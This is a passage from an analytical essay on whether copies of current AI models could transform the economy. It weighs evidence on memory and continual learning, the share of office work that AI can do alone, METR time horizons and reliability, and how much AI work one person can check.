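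Patel illustrates the third premise with a saxophone lesson. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play and also fails. He thinks that no set of notes, however good, would let a student play well at the first attempt. Each new copy of a model is in the same position as the next student. The example favours his side, though, because playing an instrument depends on physical skills that are hard to put into words, whereas a bookkeeper can easily write down which supplier always sends invoices late.

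The fourth premise comes from his experience with human editors, who became very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. Nobody had to design a separate training course for each part of their work.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that developers were paying other companies to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job like people, and that if they weren't, AGI was not close. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer might train a model to use Excel to meet current customer demand, even if it expected models to learn such things for themselves in a few years.

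His other example is more relevant to the value of copies. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replied that it wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one particular laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task.

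Suppose the training costs $50,000 and saves one technician half an hour a week, worth about $1,000 a year. The training would take 50 years to pay for itself. If 10,000 laboratories prepared their slides in the same way, every copy could use the same training, and it would save $10 million a year. Patel accepts that training common skills into a model once makes sense, but he claims that most jobs also need many skills that are specific to one company and change from day to day.

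He dismissed as "cope" the idea that AI was spreading slowly only because new technology always does. If models were like human workers, he argued, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people, because a model could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and another copy of a model that had already proved itself would carry none of the usual risk of a bad hire. This is a good argument that the models of 2025 were not like human workers. But unreliable work would also put employers off, so the argument doesn't establish that the missing ability was learning. It also doesn't rule out organisational obstacles.

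### The replies to Patel

Mowshowitz's main reply was that firms don't need a substitute for a human employee, because people can rebuild work around what models do well. He also thought Patel had given up on prompts too early. If four rewritten paragraphs were enough to teach a model his style, Patel could save a selection of such rewrites and start every session with them. Programmers could explain an improvement in a code comment, which the model would see before changing anything. Unlike the teacher in the saxophone example, someone working with a model can give it millions of words of notes, return it to the same state as often as they like, and let it build tools. Mowshowitz conceded that memory and small add-ons to the weights wouldn't change a model radically, but he thought they could teach it the kind of preferences Patel cared about.

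Greenblatt rejected the fourth premise. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do, particularly when training rewards them for a favourable judgement, and they learn less from each example. He considered both to be differences of degree, and both were shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough, and that the AI could probably run the training itself. This would also weaken the macrophage example, because training that costs $500 instead of $50,000 would pay for itself in six months.

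If training stopped, most of Mowshowitz's suggestions would still work, because they need only better prompts and software. Greenblatt's reply depends on further training, because a difference of degree in how well models learn would not shrink while the weights stayed fixed. He also argued that something other than learning held models back on most useful tasks. If so, adding memory would have a limited effect, since a model that gets confused halfway through a long job may do so again however many notes it has.

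### What memory can do with fixed weights

The simplest way to preserve experience is to put all of it in the prompt. How much fits depends on the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can work from at once. Willison noted in March 2026 that Anthropic had stopped charging extra for prompts of up to a million tokens, which is about 750,000 words. Models have also become better at finding things in long prompts. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of retrieving items from texts between 512,000 and a million tokens long.

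A context window of a million tokens still can't hold much work experience. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* argues that context windows are too short for much learning on the job, particularly if the record of the work consists of screenshots, but that they have been growing thirtyfold a year. That growth seems to have slowed, since OpenAI and Google already offered models with million-token windows in 2025.

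Notes take up far less room than a complete record of the work. In an example from *When Memories Get Good*, a task uses 500,000 tokens and leaves 1,000 tokens of new notes. If the next task also needs 500,000 tokens, a million-token window has room for the complete record of one earlier task or for notes from 500. But somebody or something has to decide what goes into the notes and which ones to load. This objection comes from zby's *In-context learning presupposes context engineering*. It responds to a view attributed to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that models may not need continual learning (the ability to keep improving from experience) because they can learn enough from their prompts.

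Notes from earlier attempts can help a model when similar cases recur. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agents could search about 700 policy documents and attempted each task four times. After each failure, the agent saw the correct sequence of actions once and wrote a rule for similar situations, which it could look up in later attempts. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's average success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. It solved 26 tasks in the first round, which began with an empty memory, and 48 in the fourth. Mistral Large, a weaker model, improved from 6.4% to 17.0%. It reached 10.3% when it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded.

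Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory software, and the feedback in their experiment was always correct, which it wouldn't be in a real bank. The memory also seems to have helped only with tasks the agents had already tried. Late in the first round, the memory contained lessons from most of the other tasks, but agents did about as well in that round as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the tasks having little in common. Still, a human clerk would probably have learned something general about the bank from the first 90 customers.

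*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn something they couldn't have known from training. Its 20 text games have hidden and often perverse rules. In one, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch. Agents played each game five or ten times with their weights fixed. Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points on a 100-point scale when it had complete records of earlier rounds, compared with 0.3 points when it had no memory of them.

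The best agents learned about as quickly as good human players. Claude Opus 5.5 improved by 23.0 points, while the highest-scoring of the 21 to 30 students in each game improved by 21.6 on average. Using only the top student from each game makes this a demanding comparison for the models. These students still had higher peak scores than the model, 84.3 against 80.1, perhaps because they tried more varied strategies.

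Li and colleagues also changed the characters or layout between rounds while keeping the rules the same. Sonnet 5 then improved less than half as fast, but Opus 5 improved only about 14% more slowly. Agents that did badly sometimes remembered what had worked without understanding why, and chose the same position on a menu after the menu had changed. How much a model gains from experience therefore depends partly on the model, and a better memory system may not make up for a weaker model.

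Results on work that resembles a job are less encouraging. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five assignments in 23.3% of the series. Feedback and a second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and scaffold. The marking is strict, since an assignment fails if it misses any one of about 27 requirements, and a failure ends the series.

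We can't tell how much the agents learned, because the experiment had no comparison group whose memory was wiped between series. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish about 24% of the series and complete about 46% of the assignments, which is close to what Opus 5 achieved. The later assignments were meant to be harder, though, so learning may have made up for the extra difficulty.

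Patel's second premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2025. A model with stored memory keeps facts, corrections and rules, and can use them in later sessions without changing its weights. His third premise is weaker too, at least for lessons that people or models can put into words. But his standard was an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences as well as a human would, and five to ten rounds of a game are a poor test of that. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) finds that agents still repeat the same errors and can't reliably improve over long deployments. In December 2025, Patel expected developers to release early forms of continual learning within a year but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with that forecast.

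### Teaching every copy at once

One advantage copies have over human employees is that they can all use what one of them has learned. When Mistral Large read the rules that Sonnet 5 had written, its success rate at the simulated bank rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, more than it gained from its own rules. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it read Mistral's rules. A bank with a thousand copies could therefore correct a mistake once and let all of them look up the correction.

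Patel expects AI to become far more valuable once models learn well, because one system could combine the experience of every job it does. He also expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work but the next thousand would meet mostly familiar problems.

Shared memory can also spread mistakes. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule learned from one kind of programming task can end up in the prompts for another kind. If a thousand copies read the same memory, they may all follow the same bad rule. Complete records make such mistakes easier to correct because they preserve the original evidence. They worked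 better with Kimi K3 than any of the methods that condensed experience into rules or summaries, though some of those methods did better with Opus 5.

Developers could also keep the same base model and train the pooled experience into its weights. Replying to Patel, Kokotajlo said that developers in the *AI 2027* scenario do this by fine-tuning a model on new data from its work every week, and eventually every day. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use their stored experience, which is some early support for combining stored experience with further training.

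*Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a more ambitious method, which updates some of the weights after every 1,000 tokens the model reads. But the model needs special training first, so a firm couldn't simply switch this on in a model it already uses.

*When Memories Get Good* argues that notes give a model more information but don't make it more intelligent, and that larger gains require the next generation of models. With fixed weights, there would be no next generation, so the bookkeeper would still have trouble with odd contracts, even with the best notes.

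## How much of today's work current models can do

Better software and stored notes make a model more useful, but copies of it can transform the economy only if it can do a large share of the work employers pay for. Published estimates of that share range from about a tenth to more than half, partly because "work that AI can do" has at least four meanings.

### One paralegal, four answers

A paralegal prepares documents and evidence for lawyers. Suppose one works for a small firm that handles injury claims. Each week she spends 10 hours summarising medical records and other evidence, 8 hours drafting letters and court forms, 6 hours looking for relevant cases, 6 hours filing incoming documents, and 10 hours talking to clients and witnesses or going to court.

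| Quantity | Which of her tasks | Hours | Share of her week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with | Summarising, drafting, searching, filing | 30 | 75% |
| Tasks AI could do alone, well enough to use without corrections | Filing, and summarising routine records | 10 | 25% |
| Tasks AI could do alone for less than she costs | Summarising routine records | 4 | 10% |
| Tasks AI does | Summarising routine records for some clients | 2 | 5% |

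The hours are invented, but the reasons they shrink apply to real jobs. AI can speed up drafting, but the paralegal has to correct the drafts, so AI can't do that task alone. It could file documents alone, but connecting it to the firm's old filing system would cost more than paying her to do it. It could summarise every client's routine records cheaply, but half the clients haven't agreed to let the firm put their medical history into an AI system.

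A person could defend 75%, 25%, 10% or 5% as the share of this job that AI can do. Whether many copies of today's AI could transform the economy or research depends mainly on what AI can do alone and at what cost, but most of the well-known figures measure what it could help with.

### Estimates from lists of tasks

Researchers usually start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that splits about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. For example, nurses set up equipment such as ventilators, and online merchants email customers to confirm orders. Raters judge what AI could do for each task, and the researchers average these ratings across occupations to get a measure called task exposure.

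*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) adapted this method from older research on automation to language models. It counted a task as exposed if AI would let a person finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality. Raters sorted the tasks into those a model could speed up this much by itself, those that would also need software built around the model, and those AI wouldn't speed up enough.

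Human raters judged that 15% of tasks were exposed to the model alone, and 47% when they included additional software. An early version of GPT-4, rating the tasks separately, gave 14% and 56%. The most quoted result gives half weight to tasks that need additional software. By that measure, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

None of these figures measures how much work AI could take over. If the exposed tasks filled 47% of working time and AI halved the time each took, people would save about 24% of their hours but still take part in every task.

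The ratings are also opinions about tasks that nobody gave to a model. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this group did not represent a wide range of occupations. People and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a model alone would be enough, but random ratings in the same proportions would have agreed about 75% of the time. Agreement was further above chance on whether a model with additional software would help, at 82% compared with about 50%. The main results also give no extra weight to the tasks that matter most in a job, which is why barbers came out as fairly exposed.

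Later estimates use other criteria. In November 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that existing technology, including robots, could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the automatable share of work at 11.7%, measured by wages. It breaks each occupation into skills and counts a skill as automatable if language models have tools for the relevant tasks.

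The second figure is more likely to be so much lower because of its criteria than because it measures wages instead of hours. McKinsey includes robots and work that technology could do in principle, while *The Iceberg Index* requires tools that already exist. Weighting by wages should raise the share, since Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed. The existence of a tool doesn't establish that AI does the work well, since a model that can search legal databases may still choose the wrong cases.

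*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study for Anthropic, came closer to measuring what AI does by combining the 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude at work. A task counted as covered if it appeared often enough in those records, with full weight for automated use and half weight when Claude only helped. In computer and mathematical occupations, the ratings suggested that AI could speed up 94% of the work, but Claude covered 33%. Coverage reached 75% for computer programmers and was zero for 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards.

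The ratings predict where people use AI. About 97% of the tasks in Anthropic's data fell into categories that the 2023 study had rated as feasible. But many feasible tasks never appeared. For example, raters had judged that a model could easily speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Anthropic's data leave out the use of competitors' models, so they understate what AI does. They may also overstate it, because people sometimes throw away what Claude produces.

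| Estimate | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, model alone | US tasks that AI could speed up at least twofold | 14–15% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, with additional software | US tasks that AI could speed up at least twofold | 47–56% |
| McKinsey | US work hours that AI and robots could in theory automate | 57% |
| *The Iceberg Index* | Wage value of tasks for which AI has tools | 11.7% |
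| Massenkoff and McCrory | Computer and mathematical work for which people use Claude | 33% |

Eloundou and colleagues expected the economic effects of language models to keep growing even if development of new capabilities stopped. Their figures give this some support, because a model with good software could be applied to much more work than a model alone, and people can build software without training new models. The figures don't measure how often the software would complete the work.

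### Tests on whole pieces of work

A better way to find out what AI can do alone is to give it the work and have experienced people judge the result. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and more than 60,000 evaluations by workers. They found that AI has improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If progress stopped, we should therefore expect models to be partly competent at most kinds of text work, rather than perfect at some and hopeless at others.

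The tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, are longer, taking people about seven hours each on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. In one example, cited by Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list and make sure it meets international health standards. Expert graders compared the model's work with a professional's and picked the better one or declared a tie.

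By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, for a total of 74%. OpenAI later reported totals of about 83% for GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and about 85% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but we can't work out from a gain alone what share of the tasks a model does well. Artificial Analysis also runs newer models on the public GDPval tasks, but its AI judge compares them with one another instead of with people, so its scores don't show that share either.

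These results don't show that AI could do 85% of office work. A tie or a win means that a grader liked the model's version at least as much as the professional's, and graders often disagree. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks. The instructions and attached files also contain everything the model needs for the job, apart from facts it can look up online, so it never has to ask a client what they want or work out which version of a spreadsheet is current.

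*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tested AI agents on real projects that freelancers had already sold to clients. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours. They include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

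When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early.

Claude Fable 5 leads the latest published results at 15.8%, or 38 projects. Import AI (2026) dates the result to July 2026 and gives it as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. With so few successes, the true rate could be from about 11% to 21% if the projects were a random sample of similar work.

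Some of the improvement came from better tools. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each result until the first had fixed it. The model also mattered. With much the same tools, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, although Fable 5 had three times their budget to make up for its higher prices.

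### Why one test gives 74% and another 4%

In February 2026, when the best model scored 74% on GDPval, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects, was 4%. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer, so the length of the projects does not seem to explain the low score. Models could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but failed at jobs that take people less time, such as transcribing a piece of music.

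The type of work explains more. Brand and Burnham note that evaluators had to judge the freelance projects by looking or listening, so the Remote Labor Index contains a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. Models are worse at these than at the documents and spreadsheets that make up most of GDPval. Accountants and paralegals do very little 3D modelling, so the index probably understates what AI can do in an ordinary office. But it also leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with a client, which could be harder still.

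Models also score lower when the documents they need are mixed in with irrelevant ones. APEX-Agents, a test of investment banking, consulting and corporate law, puts the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. In one task, the model has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains another client's papers and privacy laws from other places. The tasks take people two hours on average, and the best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 30%. The tasks were designed to be hard for models, so this score doesn't measure the share of a consultant's work that Opus could do.

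Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026), a test published that November, covers eleven valuable fields, and the best model scored 12%. Under30CEO describes one finance assignment in which a model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the top model was Claude Opus 5.5 and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters blocked some models in cybersecurity and biology, so part of the low overall score reflects what companies allow their models to do.

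AI could still be useful to a paralegal despite the zero in law. If she gave a model the right hospital record and a clear request, she could get a good summary. But she would already have done part of her job herself by finding the record and deciding what the lawyer needed to know.

### Epoch tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by testing models on its own work, where the judges knew exactly what they needed. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave agents three jobs (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). One was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 settings, which he assigned to Claude Code. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original.

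He then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey results. After two rounds of feedback totaling about 40 comments, the article still had so many errors that he preferred to start again. The last job was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which usually took him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one site and made up the footnotes.

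Ho chose jobs he expected to be difficult and spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt. He gave AI a 10% chance of managing the website by the end of 2026, and the same chance for the copying job.

Epoch later built a larger set of tasks from its regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, each earning 65% of the marks. This doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks. A research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save a colleague time, or it may have a flaw that makes her start again, as Ho did with his article.

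Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models, including the strongest now on sale. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is a single research organisation, and many office jobs are more routine than its work. Still, this is the most current evidence, and it suggests that models can do much of a professional's work but cannot take over the job.

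### When AI is cheaper than a person

Even if AI can do a task, an employer may not save money by using it. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) estimated this for computer vision, software that interprets images. American businesses would find it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for visual work that AI could do. Many had too little of this work to recover the cost of developing and maintaining a system.

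The paralegal's filing has the same problem. Suppose she costs the firm $40 an hour and spends six hours a week filing, 48 weeks a year. Her filing then costs about $11,500 a year. If connecting AI to the filing system and keeping it running costs $20,000 a year, the firm loses money by automating. A firm with ten such paralegals would save about $95,000 a year if the same $20,000 covered all of them.

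The 23% figure is probably too low for language models. Vision systems often needed separate training for each use, while millions of customers can share one language model and give it new tasks in plain English. Firms still have to pay to connect the model to their software and to deal with its mistakes.

Failed attempts can also make AI expensive. In the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and failed more than five times for every success. If it had always spent the whole budget, each success would have cost about $950, compared with the average of $633 that the freelancers charged. A client could spend less per success by giving AI only the kinds of project it is good at, such as editing sound or designing simple logos, but somebody would have to know in advance which those were.

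If copies were half the price, each success would cost no more than about $475, and AI would be cheaper than the average freelancer before counting the cost of telling good results from bad ones. But halving the price would save the paralegal's firm little, because most of its $20,000 goes to software engineers rather than tokens, and it wouldn't let AI handle her conversations with witnesses. Lower prices make it worthwhile to use AI for more of the tasks it can already do, but they extend it to new tasks only where repeated attempts help.

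### A defensible share

Nobody has tested models on a representative sample of all office work, so any overall figure involves judgment. If all office work were as difficult for AI as the tasks in the Remote Labor Index or GDPx, models could do about 12% to 16% of it on their own. That estimate is probably too low, because one test is heavy on design, the other was meant to be extremely hard, and the best result on the Remote Labor Index comes from a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

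For a more optimistic estimate, suppose that half of office time goes to tasks as self-contained as those in GDPval, and that AI can do 85% of these and nothing else. AI could then do about 43% of office work. Assuming it can do nothing else is too strict, but 85% is generous, given that no model met Epoch's standard for its staff. A defensible range for what current models can do alone is therefore 10% to 40% of office work, with a central guess of about a quarter. They could help with much more, about 90% for office and administrative jobs according to the 2023 ratings.

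For all work in the United States, the range should be roughly half as high, at 5% to 20%. This assumes that language models can do almost nothing alone outside the 47% of tasks that human raters thought the models could speed up with additional software. *The Iceberg Index* gives an estimate near the middle of this range, but it uses a different criterion, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The share would be lower for the whole world, where a larger proportion of people farm, build and sell things in person.

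These figures are well below Karnofsky's threshold of one half. If the human raters were right, even a model that did every exposed task on its own would do just under half of all tasks. It could still pass the threshold measured by wages, since exposed jobs tend to pay more. The greatest uncertainty is how much office time people spend on self-contained tasks. If the true share is 80% instead of half, the optimistic estimate rises from about 43% to 68% of office work.

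## Reliability and the human time needed to check AI work

Current models may be able to do about a quarter of office work on their own, but they sometimes fail. Somebody has to find the failures before they do harm, and running more copies creates more work to check without adding people to check it. The third premise of the case for copies, that people can manage the copies' errors, therefore depends on how often models fail and how much human time each failure takes.

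### What a 50% time horizon means

The best-known measure of how well models handle longer tasks is METR's time horizon. METR assembled more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person, usually by paying people to attempt it. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is a measure of difficulty, not of how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

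A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on two-hour tasks about half the time overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart in advance could give GPT-5 the first group and never check its work. Otherwise, the employer would have to check everything and would find a failure about half the time.

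For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts recognising when it is likely to fail as part of a system's reliability, along with producing consistent results and coping with unusual conditions. It warns that a more capable model isn't automatically more reliable.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They come with complete instructions, and software can score the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced time horizons, found that models struggled more when they got no clear feedback or had to search for information. METR's human testers knew no more about each project than a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

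### From 50% to 99%

Nobody would use a payroll system that paid half the staff correctly. To estimate what models can do at higher success rates, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes are those a person would need. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

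0.5^(t/T)

and the longest task it can complete with probability p is

T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, this gives 3.9 hours at a success rate of 80%, 1.8 hours at 90%, and about 10 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten, so at 99.9% it is about one minute.

As in the 32-step job, one failed step ruins the whole task, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that the resulting curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve.

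METR also estimates time horizons at an 80% success rate, which allows a test. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures are METR's original estimates.

| Model | Horizon at 50% | Ord's prediction at 80% | METR's estimate at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
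| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction is too high every time, and for Opus 4.5 it is more than three times the measured value. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. Estimates for a single model are noisy, but anyone who judged Opus 4.5 by its 50% horizon would have overestimated how much work it could do reliably.

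Ord has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds a number k to the formula:

0.5^((t/T)^k)

This is Ord's original model when k is 1, but when k is below 1 the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With k at 0.6, a 12-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to 1.8 hours at 80% and 37 seconds at 99%. The same curve predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer to METR's 27 minutes but still too high.

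*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't establish that agents become less likely to fail once they get past the start of a job. The curve would have the same shape if each task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were much harder than others of the same length. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Zhao cites an analysis in which the model either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In another analysis that Zhao cites, the horizon for succeeding four times in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single success. It would have been four times shorter if all tasks of the same length had the same constant failure rate.

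Failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, so running the model again is less likely to fix them. But a firm that gives its AI the same jobs month after month can learn which ones are safe to give it.

The 99% time horizon, the length of task that models can complete 99% of the time, remains very uncertain. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, and that the data don't favour either. METR publishes no 99% figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

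### The newest horizons

The 12-hour figure is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January, METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It later warned that its figures were unreliable above 16 hours.

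On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means the models finish 40-hour tasks 50% of the time, Ord's original formula predicts that they finish 13-hour tasks 80% of the time and 35-minute tasks 99% of the time. The Weibull curve gives 6 hours at 80% and 2 minutes at 99%.

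The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Success rates inside a company are also lower than benchmark horizons imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 95% of three-hour tasks under the constant-rate model, or 86% under the Weibull curve. The gap is partly due to which tasks people hand over, since researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve.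 But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's numbers are a better guide than benchmark horizons for planning a firm's work. They suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours, and considerably less for some kinds of work, since agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

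AI is more consistent on shorter tasks, but still not consistent enough for many jobs. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions on a test for financial and data analysts correctly in all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must then be between 62.5% and 91%, depending on how concentrated its failures are on particular questions.

### How much one person can oversee

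Oversight capacity is the amount of AI work that the available people can direct, check and correct. Suppose that "an hour of AI work" means the amount a person would take an hour to do. Checking it takes a supervisor 10 minutes. It is wrong 20% of the time, and each failure costs her an hour of repairs. On average, an hour of AI work then takes

10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes

of her time. Her output is multiplied by 60/22, or about 2.7, so in an eight-hour day she can turn out about 22 hours of finished work. If the AI works four times as fast as a person, one copy can produce that much in five and a half hours. A second copy would only make her queue longer.

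All these numbers are invented, so the table changes them one at a time, except in the last row, to show how much each one matters.

| Change to the example | Human minutes per hour of AI work | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2.7 |
| Checking takes 30 minutes | 42 | 1.4 |
| Checking takes 2 minutes | 14 | 4.3 |
| Checking takes no time | 12 | 5 |
| AI fails 50% of the time | 40 | 1.5 |
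| AI fails 5% of the time | 13 | 4.6 |
| AI never fails, but she still checks | 10 | 6 |
| Each repair takes 3 hours | 46 | 1.3 |
| Each repair takes 15 minutes | 13 | 4.6 |
| Checking takes 2 minutes and AI fails 2% of the time | 3.2 | 19 |

If a person spent 10 minutes checking each hour of a model's work, even a perfect model would raise her output at most sixfold. Large gains require both faster checking and failures that are rarer or easier to fix. A stronger model would help with the failures, which is one reason to think transforming the economy or research requires stronger systems. But better tests and clearer reports can speed up checking without changing the model's weights.

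The example leaves out the time she spends explaining the job. Adding 10 minutes for that would reduce the multiplier from 2.7 to 1.9. The example also assumes that she catches every failure. If she missed one in ten, and each missed failure led to 10 hours of extra work later, the multiplier would fall from the original 2.7 to 1.8.

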